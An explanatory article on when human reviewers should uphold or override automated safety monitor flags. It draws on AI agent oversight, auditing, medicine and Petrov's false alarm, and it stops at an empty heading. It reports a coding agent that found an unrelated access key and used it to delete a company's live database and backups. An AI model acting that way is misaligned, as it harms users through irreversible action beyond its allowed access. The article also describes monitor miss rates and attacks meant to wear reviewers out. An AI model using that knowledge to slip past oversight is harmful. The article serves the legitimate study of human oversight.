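# When Human Reviewers Override Automated Safety Monitors as Stakes Rise

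## Monitors, flags and the people who review them

An automated safety monitor is a program that checks actions, records or cases as they come in and flags some of them as dangerous or wrong. In many workplaces, a flag goes to a human reviewer, who either upholds it, for example by stopping the action, or overrides it and lets the case proceed. Hospitals, audit firms and control rooms have worked this way for a long time. More recently, software companies have had people review flags on the actions of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to run commands, edit files or spend money on someone's behalf. Researchers disagree about how reviewers' decisions change when more is at stake and when reviewers will have to answer for their decisions.

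On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software. It hit a problem with its credentials, found an access key in an unrelated file, and used the key to delete storage at the cloud provider, Railway, that belonged to the live system. The deletion took nine seconds and, according to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, Railway's setup required no confirmation. Some rental firms could find no record of customers who were arriving to pick up their cars. Railway later restored the data.

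Suppose instead that a monitor checks the command before it runs, flags it as destructive and pauses the agent, and a developer at PocketOS gets a message with a minute to decide. Deleting a broken storage volume in staging is routine, and the agent's explanation makes this deletion sound routine too. The developer would have to open Railway's console to find out that the live database is on the same volume. Stopping a harmless clean-up would only leave the agent idle for a few minutes, whereas allowing the real deletion would erase the company's bookings.

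An auditor can face the same kind of decision at a slower pace. Her firm's fraud model flags a run of sales from the last week of the year as probably fictitious, but the client's finance director has invoices and an explanation for them. She can hold up the audit and demand more evidence, or accept the client's figures despite the flag. A hospital doctor prescribes an antibiotic to a patient who takes a blood thinner, and the prescribing software warns that the combination can cause bleeding. He remembers that this patient has taken both before without trouble, and he must either change the prescription or dismiss the warning. Programs like these are decision aids, which recommend an action but leave the decision to a professional.

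Pauses like the imagined one at PocketOS already exist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a common design among the major agent platforms, in which the agent stops before a consequential action, a person gets structured information about it, and the agent resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Many of these pauses are permission prompts, which appear for every action of a certain kind, whether or not anything looks wrong. A flag gives the reviewer more information than a prompt because a monitor has already singled out the case.

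Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has both. Since August 2026 new sessions on most of its individual and team plans start in what Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes as auto mode. A classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user for the go-ahead, and a user who gets that request is a reviewer with a flag in front of them. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to ordinary prompts. A few categories, such as sending a company's code or secrets elsewhere, come close to being hard stops, flags that the first reviewer has no power to override. (The user can still switch auto mode off or run the command by hand.)

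### The four outcomes

The reviewer has two choices, and the danger is either real or not, which the reviewer does not yet know.

| | The danger is real | There is no danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer upholds the flag | Right uphold: the live database survives | Needless stop: a harmless clean-up waits |
| Reviewer overrides the flag | Missed danger: the bookings are gone | Right override: the work goes on |

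This table scores the person and the monitor together, and only on cases that the monitor has flagged. Research on alarms usually starts by scoring the machine alone. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, sort an alarm system's results into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. These categories don't match the ones in this table. A monitor's false alarm leads to a needless stop only if the reviewer upholds it, and a danger that the monitor misses never reaches the reviewer as a flag, so careful review of flags can't catch it. The reviewer needs to know the monitor's predictive value, which is the share of its flags that point to a real danger. That share and the losses on each side determine when an override is the right decision.

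People also respond to a monitor when it raises no flag. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), distinguished compliance, which means acting as a warning directs, from reliance, which means taking no precautions as long as there is no warning. A developer can show low compliance and high reliance. He clicks past most flags because he thinks they are noise, and he never looks at the agent's other actions because he assumes the monitor would have flagged anything serious. Researchers dispute whether the two responses vary independently, since false alarms weakened both in some experiments. An override is a failure to comply, and it gives an observer little evidence of how much the same person trusts the monitor when it raises no flag.

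### Stakes and accountability

Stakes are the size of the losses that follow from a wrong decision. Missing a danger and stopping needlessly often lead to very unequal losses. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) gives a clear example. The train may brake unnecessarily and run late if the detector mistakes an object for a person, but somebody may die if it misses a person.

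Upholding a flag can also kill people. During the war in Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three pilots. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, according to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006). The system would fire unless they objected, so doing nothing had the same result as agreeing. A paused coding agent, by contrast, stays paused until somebody answers. A careful reviewer therefore can't decide which way to lean just from knowing that the stakes are high. The decision also depends on how much harm each mistake would do and what happens if the reviewer runs out of time.

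Accountability is the expectation that one will have to justify a decision to someone who can reward or punish. It is easy to confuse with stakes because the two usually rise together, as organisations investigate large losses and forget small ones. But one can be high while the other is low. If the platform keeps no record of who approved the deletion at PocketOS, the stakes are high but the reviewer has little accountability. An auditor whose working papers on a small charity will all go to an inspector is highly accountable, even though the charity has little to lose.

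Suppose a hospital finds that its doctors rarely override warnings about lethal drug combinations. The doctors may have feared for the patient or feared an inquiry, and the hospital's records can't show which. An experimenter can separate the two motives by raising the risk to the patient while holding the risk of an inquiry fixed, or the reverse.

Accountability also pushes reviewers toward upholding flags or overriding them, depending on whom they answer to. A safety board will want to know why someone overrode a flag before an accident, but it is unlikely to meet over a needless stop. A product manager waiting for a release may ask about needless stops every day.

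People may also not feel the accountability they formally have. Cummings argues that operators can come to see the automation as being in charge, and that a computer interface can then serve as a "moral buffer" that lets them keep an ethical distance from what they do. If so, a reviewer whose name is in the approval log may not expect to answer for the decision.

### Two opposite errors

Algorithm aversion is preferring human judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is known to do better. For example, a commuter whose navigation app once sent her into a traffic jam might choose her own routes from then on, even though the app's routes are faster on most days and she has forgiven herself for many wrong choices of her own. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the phenomenon in *Algorithm Aversion*, where they reported that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly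 than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Their finding is mostly about people who have watched the algorithm perform, so it is narrower than the general dislike of machines that the phrase suggests.

Automation bias means following an automated recommendation, or assuming that no alert means no problem, instead of checking for oneself. In October 2006, an 80-year-old driver near Hamburg followed his navigation system's directions past a series of warning signs and barricades and into a giant pile of sand (PRI, 2014). *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) collects 158 detailed news reports of catastrophic incidents involving such devices. These reports can't show how common the error is, because newspapers don't cover drivers who notice the problem and turn round. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on simulated flight tasks and related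 studies, divides automation bias into two kinds of error. The Hamburg driver made a commission error, which means following an automated directive despite contrary evidence. An omission error happens when a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid didn't detect it.

Algorithm aversion leads reviewers to override correct flags, while automation bias leads them to uphold incorrect flags and overlook anything the monitor did not flag. A single override is not enough to show either bias. A doctor who dismisses a warning may do so because he knows his patient. Someone who ignores a smoke detector that goes off whenever anyone makes toast is not showing a worrying aversion to algorithms, because the detector is no better than its owner at detecting fires.

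AI agents complicate this because the reviewer has to choose between two systems that disagree. When the agent proposes to delete the volume and the monitor flags the deletion, a developer who approves it may distrust the monitor or trust the agent too much, and the log records the same click either way. Writers on agents tend to focus on trust in the agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe users who approve prompt after prompt until they stop paying attention, and list automation bias among the causes of poor oversight. They also note that the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to override or disregard a system's outputs. That power protects people from a system's bad decisions, but it can also let a dangerous action through when the output is a safety flag.

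### Four views of what higher stakes do

Four accounts compete over how the reviewer's decision changes as the possible losses grow.

- High stakes turn people away from the machine, because they want a human being to make a decision that matters, and so they override more flags, including the correct ones.
- High stakes make people check more carefully, so that they override more of the false flags and fewer of the true ones.
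- People choose the decision they could best defend afterwards, which depends on who will ask and what that person would accept as an answer.
- Stakes matter less than the number and accuracy of the flags, so a reviewer who has seen forty false ones this week will probably wave through the next, whatever it concerns.

More than one of these explanations could be true of the same reviewer, but they lead to different advice. If the last is right, a company worried about overrides should invest in a more accurate monitor, and lecturing reviewers about how serious their work is will do little. If the third is right, the company should look at what its managers ask about.

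Direct evidence on people who review flags on AI systems is scarce. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found no earlier study of how developers decide on individual permission requests from coding agents. They interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the permission questions, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This fits the second view, but the data are self-reported.

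Most existing experiments compare something other than stakes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions under three permission designs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of supervising an agent with 48 participants. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants worked with an agent whose output sometimes had silent defects, so they had to notice problems unprompted. Anthropic ran a much larger test, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one planted dangerous command, presented as an ordinary permission prompt. It measured whether people spot a danger unaided, so no tester had a monitor's flag to override.

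*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds a similar gap in research on human oversight of AI generally, where most work is either conceptual or a controlled study of a rather artificial checking task. Much of the evidence on stakes and accountability therefore comes from auditors, doctors and laboratory volunteers, and it applies imperfectly to people overseeing AI. An auditor may have days to think about one disputed figure, whereas one practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained of having to click something every ten seconds. The students in the first alarm experiment by Manzey and colleagues could earn a bonus of at most eight euros. Doctors reviewing drug-interaction alerts also don't face an adversary seeking their approval, while the Singapore Consensus cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show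 them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

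## When overriding a flag is the right decision

A reviewer who knows only that the monitor flagged a case can still work out whether stopping or overriding does less harm on average. The calculation uses the probability p that the danger is real, the harm L from a missed danger and the harm C from a needless stop, and p is the easiest of the three to get badly wrong.

### How often a flag is right

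Suppose a company's coding agents take 100,000 actions in a month, and one in 1,000 is harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the 100 harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the 99,900 harmless ones. Reviewers therefore get 2,088 flags, of which 90, or about 4.3%, are for harmful actions and 1,998 are for harmless ones. That 4.3% is the monitor's predictive value, and it is the reviewer's p until they learn more about the case.

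A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 2% of harmless ones can still be wrong about most of its flags, because harmless actions are far more common. If one action in 100 were harmful, the monitor's predictive value, the share of its flags that are correct, would be about 31%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a general formula for adjusting a probability when the proportion of harmful cases changes. The formula assumes that the harmful cases and the harmless cases each look the same as before.

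These numbers are close to those of real monitors. In Anthropic's test with paid testers, the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands. The rate of false flags depends heavily on how developers tune the monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for an earlier version with two stages. A fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage, which re-examined only what the filter had flagged, cut the false flags to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%, though both miss rates come from only 52 dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, about 1% of the filter's flags would be correct, compared with about 17% of the flags that survived the second stage. A reviewer should treat the two kinds of flag very differently, even though they come from the same product.

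### The override threshold

A reviewer who overrides a flag loses L with probability p, so overriding costs pL on average. Upholding the flag costs C if there was no danger, which has probability 1 − p, so upholding costs (1 − p)C on average. Overriding is cheaper when

pL < (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) < C, and therefore

p < C/(C + L)

The right-hand side is the override threshold. Elkan derives the same rule for programs that sort cases into two classes, and Pauker and Kassirer published a medical version in 1975. Under their rule, as Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) state it in *The threshold model revisited*, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with L and H with C gives the override threshold.

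If a needless stop costs the company $500 in idle time and a missed danger costs $5,000 in repairs, upholding a flag is worthwhile only when the chance that it is real exceeds 500/5,500, or 9.1%. Only 4.3% of flags are real, so a reviewer with no other information should override. Over the month, overriding all 2,088 flags lets 90 harmful actions through and costs $450,000, while upholding them all costs $999,000. Anyone who later investigates one of the 90 will find that the reviewer dismissed a correct warning, but overriding it was still the right decision given what the reviewer knew.

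If the agents move to a system where a missed danger costs $50,000 and a needless stop still costs $500, the threshold drops to about 1%, and upholding the flags is right. Overriding every flag would cost $4.5 million.

If both losses grow tenfold, to $5,000 and $50,000, the threshold goes back to 9.1% and overriding is right again. Elkan points out that multiplying every cost by the same positive number doesn't change the best decisions, just as counting in cents instead of dollars wouldn't.

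| Cost of a needless stop (C) | Loss from a missed danger (L) | Override threshold | Average loss per flag from overriding | Average loss per flag from upholding | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 | $5,000 | 9.1% | $216 | $478 | Override |
| $500 | $50,000 | 1.0% | $2,155 | $478 | Uphold |
| $5,000 | $5,000 | 50% | $216 | $4,784 | Override |
| $5,000 | $50,000 | 9.1% | $2,155 | $4,784 | Override |

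When the stakes rise, reviewers should override less often if the harm from missed dangers has grown more than the harm from needless stops, and more often if it has grown less. If both have grown in proportion, reviewers should override as often as before, at least when they can't find out more about the case.

Pilots deal with a needless stop whose cost grows by the second. Abandoning a takeoff at low speed is usually safe. Close to the decision speed, the highest speed at which the crew can still start to stop safely, abandoning it risks running off the end of the runway. According to SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff*, crews normally stop for any significant malfunction below a set speed, usually 80 or 100 knots, and above it only for major ones such as an engine failure or fire. Many modern aircraft suppress non-critical alerts during the fast part of the run. The training slides in ICAO's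 *Takeoff Safety* list eight reasons to stop at low speed and two at high speed. They also cover 97 accidents and incidents that followed abandoned takeoffs, and judge that the crew could have avoided 52% of them by continuing. (That sample leaves out the stops that went well, so it can't show how often stopping is a mistake.)

Often both losses grow, but at different rates. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a legitimate payment annoys the customer, which Elkan prices at $20, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment only if the probability of fraud is above 23%. The threshold is 3.8% for a $1,000 payment and 2.1% for a $10,000 payment. It never falls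 below about 2%, because the income the bank gives up by refusing a legitimate payment also grows with the amount.

### Putting numbers on the losses

L should include only what upholding the flag would save. Railway eventually restored PocketOS's data, so the deletion caused a smaller loss than permanently losing the bookings would have. A reviewer at the time couldn't have known the data would be restored, but could have allowed for the possibility. Upholding a flag is also worth less if it only delays the harm than if it prevents it.

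Averages also mislead when a single loss could close the company. L then has to include the loss of the company, which may be far more than the repair bill. People can also reasonably disagree about how to weigh one kind of harm against another. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term to the medical formula to account for this, so that a patient who dreads the side effects more than the disease gets a higher threshold for accepting treatment. The formula here counts losses to everyone affected but excludes what the reviewer could lose from being blamed.

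The estimate of p should also not depend on the size of the loss. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), a study of AI systems that review code, uses the same ten-to-one ratio of losses and gets the same 9.1% threshold. It treats probability and loss as separate quantities, so a change in the losses should move the threshold but not the probability. A developer who thinks "this would be a disaster, so the flag is probably right" has confused the two. The possible disaster is a good reason to uphold a flag that is probably wrong, but it isn't evidence that the agent has made a mistake.

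None of this describes how people actually decide. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that the medical model is not widely used because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors use.

### What a check is worth

The reviewer can often look into a case before deciding, which the calculation so far leaves out. With a perfect check, he would know whether the danger is real and avoid both kinds of mistake. Without one, he would make the choice with the smaller average loss, either pL or (1 − p)C. A perfect check is therefore worth the smaller of those two amounts.

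In the original example, this is about $216 per flag. When both losses grow tenfold, it rises to about $2,155, but the threshold stays the same. If a thorough investigation costs $1,000 in engineer time, the reviewer should override without investigating in the first case and investigate in the second. Higher stakes can therefore justify a much more careful investigation even when they don't change what the reviewer would decide without one.

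The value of checking also explains why a monitor can be useful even when most of its flags are wrong. The company might as well switch the monitor off if reviewers simply override every flag. Only 10 of the 97,912 actions it doesn't flag are harmful, so a perfect check on one of them is worth about 50 cents. Checking a flagged action is worth over 400 times as much, so reviewers can use the flags to decide which actions to check.

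Real checks are imperfect, so *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* treats the value of perfect information as an upper bound on their value. It adds that information has value only if it changes the decision. In a medical example from National Academies Press, the probability of disease is 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. A doctor who would treat the patient at 76% would do so after either result, so the test has no value for that decision.

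Suppose a developer can quickly check the cloud console. The check reveals 80% of real dangers and wrongly suggests trouble in 5% of harmless cases.

| Losses | Value of a perfect check | Value of the quick look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C = $500, L = $5,000 | $216 | $148 |
| C = $500, L = $50,000 | $478 | $23 |
| C = $5,000, L = $5,000 | $216 | Nothing |
| C = $5,000, L = $50,000 | $2,155 | $1,485 |

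When only the loss from a missed danger grows, the developer gains very little from the quick look. If it finds nothing, the probability of danger falls from 4.3% to about 0.94%, barely below the 1% threshold. When only the loss from a needless stop grows, the developer should override the flag regardless of what the quick look finds, because even a worrying result raises the probability to only 42%, which is below the 50% threshold.

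Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), uses two thresholds for this. A doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. If the quick look costs $30 of the developer's time, he should take it in the original example whenever p is between about 1.4% and 30%. With L at $50,000 and C still at $500, that range shifts to between about 0.14% and 4.2%. An ordinary flag, at 4.3%, is now just above the range, so the developer should uphold it straight away unless he has time for a better check.

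More information can also make a reviewer worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports tests in which AI models, not people, judged whether work was correct. When the models also got a detailed trace of how the work had been done, they missed none of the flawed items instead of 1.4%, but wrongly rejected 60% of the correct items instead of 39%. With equal numbers of flawed and correct items, the trace is worth using only if a miss is at least about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. If only one item in 1,000 were flawed and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be about 15,000 times as harmful.

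### Information the monitor lacks

The 4.3% is an average over all 2,088 flags, and a reviewer often knows something that makes a particular flag different from the rest. For example, the developer may have created the storage volume that morning to test a script, and may know that nothing else uses it.

The effect of such a fact is easier to see in odds. There are 90 real flags and 1,998 false ones, so the odds that a flag is real are about 1 to 22. If a fact is five times as common among false flags as among real ones, the odds fall to about 1 to 111, a probability of 0.9%. That is just under the threshold for upholding a flag even when a missed danger costs $50,000 and a needless stop $500. A reviewer who knows this fact is therefore right to override the flag, although a colleague who doesn't know it would be right to uphold it. If a fact is instead three times as common among real flags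 as among false ones, the probability rises to about 12%, and upholding is right even with the original, smaller losses.

Anthropic reports in its account of auto mode that, in most of the misses that its staff examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous operation but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, and the agent tried to overwrite the shared history of the code. The user knows whether they meant that. The classifier can also make the opposite mistake and flag a drastic action that the user wanted but never spelled out.

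The agent's own explanation deserves much less weight. An agent will describe a deletion as routine whether or not it has correctly understood which volume it is deleting, so its explanation doesn't change p. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from its classifier's input, partly so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, but a human reviewer usually sees them.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had to weigh several clues of this kind on September 26, 1983. He was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, where his job was to validate warnings from a new system of early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight the computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. In BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that the system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". He telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters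 and reported a malfunction. Twenty-three minutes later nothing had happened, and he knew he had been right. (Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, write that he took no action, which doesn't fit his own account of the call.)

Petrov's main reason for judging the alert false, according to Forden and colleagues, was that he expected any American attack to be massive, and nobody would start a war with just five missiles. A faulty system could easily report five, so the small number was strong evidence of a false alarm. Petrov also doubted the satellites, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, and the system had been rushed into service. He told the BBC that the clarity of the alert bothered him too, because it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks and he wasn't sure this was possible in the circumstances.

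Radar operators told him that they had registered no missiles. At first, this was weak evidence against an attack, because ground radars couldn't detect a warhead until it rose above the horizon. The satellites were supposed to give about 30 minutes' warning and the radars only about 15, so the operators would have had nothing to report in the first minutes of a real attack either. The lack of radar detections became stronger evidence of a false alarm the longer it lasted.

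Petrov was never certain, and thirty years later he put the odds at 50-50. At those odds, overriding was right only if confirming a false alarm would have been worse than dismissing a real one. That seems plausible, because confirming a false alarm could have helped to start a nuclear war, whereas dismissing a real one would have given the Soviet leadership less warning of a war that had already begun. Several levels of command above Petrov would have assessed the alarm, and Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have reached the General Staff automatically, so the popular story that he single-handedly prevented a war probably overstates his part.

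The suspected cause of the alarm is sunlight that reflected off high clouds over a missile base in Montana and into the sensors of the one satellite that was watching. If so, the false alarm might well have passed further checks on that satellite's data too. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that at least one of the two views would always be free of reflections.

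## The view that higher stakes turn people away from the machine

Petrov distrusted the satellites when the stakes were extremely high. He had good reasons, but some researchers think people turn away from machines on important decisions even without such reasons. On this view, a developer who accepts the monitor's flags on test files will start to overrule them once the live database is involved, because such an important decision seems to need a human. Reviewers would then be most likely to override a correct flag when missing a danger would do the most harm.

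The view is hard to test in workplaces, where people often have good reasons to doubt a machine. The most useful experiments remove those reasons by using a machine that succeeds more often than a human expert and telling people both success rates.

### Choosing between a program and an expert

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) ran such an experiment with 143 students at Ostfalia University in Germany. Each student played a business owner choosing whether an algorithm or a human expert would carry out a service. The algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the expert 60%, and the student earned €4 for a success. A card drawn from a pack of ten decided the outcome, with seven winning cards in the algorithm's pack and six in the expert's, so students had no reason to doubt the odds. Choosing the expert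 cost a student 40 cents on average, whatever the service was.

Each student saw one of six services. Mistakes could have serious consequences in three of them (driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files) and less serious ones in the rest (matchmaking for a dating site, choosing recipes for meal boxes and forecasting the weather). In the serious scenarios, 49% of students rejected the algorithm, compared with 29% in the others (p = 0.014, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 1.4% of the time).

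The students also rated how serious their own scenario was, from 0 to 10. Everyone who gave a 0 or a 1 chose the algorithm, but only a little over half of those who gave a 9 or a 10 did. Each extra point lowered the probability of choosing the algorithm by 3.9%, with a plausible range of 0.5% to 7.3%. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they expected students to think harder about serious decisions and therefore notice the algorithm's better odds.

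Driverless cars and weather forecasts differ in much more than seriousness. Computers have produced weather forecasts for decades, while few of these students can have ridden in a driverless car, and some may not have believed the 70%. Filiz and colleagues tried to address this problem by comparing all ten ways of splitting the six scenarios into two groups of three. Splitting by seriousness gave the largest difference, but splitting by how well established the technology is came close behind (p = 0.056). Six scenarios are too few to separate the effects of the two factors. The students also rated choosing recipes at 7.9 for seriousness, not far below criminal files at 8.7, so the groups were closer together in seriousness than their labels suggest.

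The success rates also didn't show how bad the failures would be. A student might imagine that a driverless car fails by hitting someone and a chauffeur fails by turning up late. Paying 40 cents for a human driver isn't obviously a mistake for that student.

Two of the researchers ran another study with new colleagues and changed only the consequences. In Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, 150 students imagined helping to manage a large company that needed outside advice. They could follow an experienced management consultant, who was right 60% of the time, or a specialised computer program, which was right 70% of the time. Half read that the decision would barely affect profits. The other half read that a wrong decision would hurt profits dramatically and might end the company. The instructions made the consequences of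 a failure the same whether the consultant or the program had caused it.

The share who chose the consultant rose from 17% to 31%. That is a large rise, but with 75 students in each group it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The researchers had predicted the direction this time, and a one-sided test would halve the p-value. Even so, the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a rise of about 27 percentage points.

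The paper puts more weight on the 99 business students, who may have found the scenario more familiar. Among them, the share who chose the consultant rose from 12% when little was at stake to 36% when the company might fail (p = 0.008). Among the other 51 students, it fell from 7 of 23 (30%) to 6 of 28 (21%). These groups are far too small to show a real reversal, but the difference suggests that the weaker result for all 150 students is the one to rely on, especially since the hypothesis was about all of them.

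In both experiments the serious consequences were imaginary, and the students' own money was the same in every condition. Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024), in *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, made students feel that they had something of their own to lose. First, 200 students worked through 50 rounds of a tedious coding task. Half received a €5 note and then had to make an investment that could lose €3 of it. The others received €2 and could gain €3 more. Both groups could therefore end up with either €2 or €5, and they faced the same odds. An automated adviser failed 30% of the time and a human market expert 40%.

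Of the participants who could lose money, 23% chose the human expert, compared with 9% of those who could only gain (p = 0.007). Again the researchers had expected the reverse, because they thought fear of losing money would push people toward the better odds. Their explanation is that losing earned money feels more serious than missing a bonus of the same size. That is plausible, but the amount at risk was €3 in both groups, so the experiment changed only how the stakes felt. Bizer and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yongling Lin and colleagues (2023) in which the difference between gains and losses had no effect on trust in a computer's advice.

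All three results agree, and two of them surprised the researchers, which makes wishful analysis a less likely explanation. But all three come from one laboratory and one university's students, and findings elsewhere are mixed. Filiz and colleagues cite a study by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova that varied how much an algorithm's error would harm the people affected and found no effect on aversion. Most participants also chose the algorithm in every condition of the three German experiments, though only 51% did in the serious scenarios of 2023. The evidence supports the claim that the minority who reject the algorithm grows as the stakes rise, but not that people in general reject it.

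### Prizes, penalties and auditors

An older line of research gave people an incentive to be accurate and observed how they used a good decision aid. In *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) showed students the grades of 20 other students and asked them to predict which ones had graduated with honours. They gave the students a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. According to *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, a review of 74 studies by Camerer and Hogarth (1999), unpaid students mostly used the formula and got 66% right, while students who were paid ten cents a prediction tended to abandon it and got 63% right.

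The review's summary table has different figures, with 70% for unpaid students and 64% and 66% under two payment schemes, but paid students do worse in both versions. The gap is about one extra mistake in 20 predictions. Following the formula means accepting about six wrong answers in 20, and someone who badly wants to do better will probably look for exceptions. In line with this, *An examination of the factors that influence an auditor's decision* (Hayes, 2006) reports that unpaid students who had also heard a warning against abandoning the formula were more consistent and changed strategy less often than the others.

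Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, found something similar among 182 professional auditors. They predicted companies' bond ratings, in four categories, from three financial measures. Some had a decision aid that turned the measures into a score. Some could win a prize, worth about $121 in 1997 money, that went to each of the top two auditors in a group of 51. Camerer and Hogarth give the average number of correct ratings:

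| | No prize | Prize for the top two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the aid | 4.64 | 5.58 |
| With the aid | 6.38 | 6.04 |

The prize made auditors more accurate when they worked without the aid. Feedback on their results and a requirement to justify their ratings in writing also helped, raising the averages to 5.55 and 5.31. When auditors had the aid, the prize made them less accurate, and according to Hayes, adding any of these pressures to the aid reduced reliance, accuracy and consistency. The aid added 1.74 correct ratings for auditors who had no prize to win and only 0.46 for those who did. Auditors under pressure still did better with the aid than without it, so they must have used it to some extent, but they used it too little.

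The prize itself may explain part of this. When only the top two of 51 auditors win, following the aid is a poor strategy because everyone else can follow it too. Departing from it usually lowers an auditor's score but occasionally lifts it above the rest. The variance of the scores did rise, from 1.85 to 3.35, when auditors had both the aid and the prize. But competition can't fully explain the older result, because the students who earned a fixed sum per prediction had no rivals to beat and still abandoned a good formula.

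Both studies compared some payment with none. Camerer and Hogarth found across their 74 studies that moving from no payment to a small one often changes performance, whereas raising a modest payment further usually does little. The two studies are therefore better evidence about the effect of introducing stakes than about the effect of raising them. Camerer and Hogarth also warned that many of the studies in which payment hurt performance have unclear methods, and suggested replicating them.

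In *The Effects of Decision Consequences on Auditors' Reliance on Decision Aids*, Boatsman, Moeckel and Pei (1997) studied a situation much closer to that of a reviewer with a fraud monitor. They had 118 auditors use a computerised checklist to judge how likely it was that a client's managers had committed fraud, and then choose an audit plan. Some of the auditors faced penalties for choosing badly. The study distinguished ignoring the aid in favour of one's own judgment from intentional shifting, in which an auditor reaches the same prediction as the aid and then deliberately moves away from it.

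Later writers disagree about what the study found. *The Effect of Time Pressure, Task Complexity and Litigation Risk* cites it as showing that auditors rely on decision aids when audit failure is more costly. That paper reports that its own auditors relied more on an aid when they thought a lawsuit was likely. Hayes describes nearly the opposite result, with the study's auditors intentionally shifting away from the aid's recommendation once there was a penalty scheme. The penalties also failed to stop them from ignoring the aid, except under two designs. One penalized both too much auditing and too little, and the other added a penalty for overriding the aid.

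Hayes's account is more detailed, and it shows how the other account could have arisen, since some penalties did make auditors pay attention to the aid. But penalties also produced intentional shifting, so "more costly failure, more reliance" summarizes the study poorly. Penalties more likely drove auditors away from the aid unless the scheme was designed to make abandoning it expensive.

It would still be wrong to count this shifting as overriding. Suppose an auditor agrees with the checklist that fraud is unlikely, and the checklist recommends a light audit. If missing a fraud carries a heavy penalty, he may sensibly depart from that recommendation and choose a more thorough audit to be safe. The same caution would lead a reviewer to uphold a safety flag even if he doubted it. Hayes does not report which way the auditors shifted, so the study can't show that high stakes lead people to dismiss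 warnings.

In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) studied auditors who received something much more like a warning, in the form of evidence that contradicted a client's own estimate. The evidence came from either their firm's AI system or a human specialist, and the auditors proposed smaller adjustments to the client's figures when it came from the AI. A smaller adjustment is a partial override, because the auditor accepts that something is wrong but lets more of the client's number stand. The experiment didn't raise the stakes, so it shows that professionals can discount contradictory evidence from a machine, but not that they discount it more when the stakes are higher.

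Some evidence goes against even that limited claim. Hayes summarises a study by Swinney (1999) in which auditors used advice from an expert system to judge whether banks had set aside enough for bad loans. They relied on the system too much, especially when its output was negative. The result is weak because the study had only 29 auditors, but it is relevant because a safety monitor's flag is also a negative output.

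### Why stakes might have this effect

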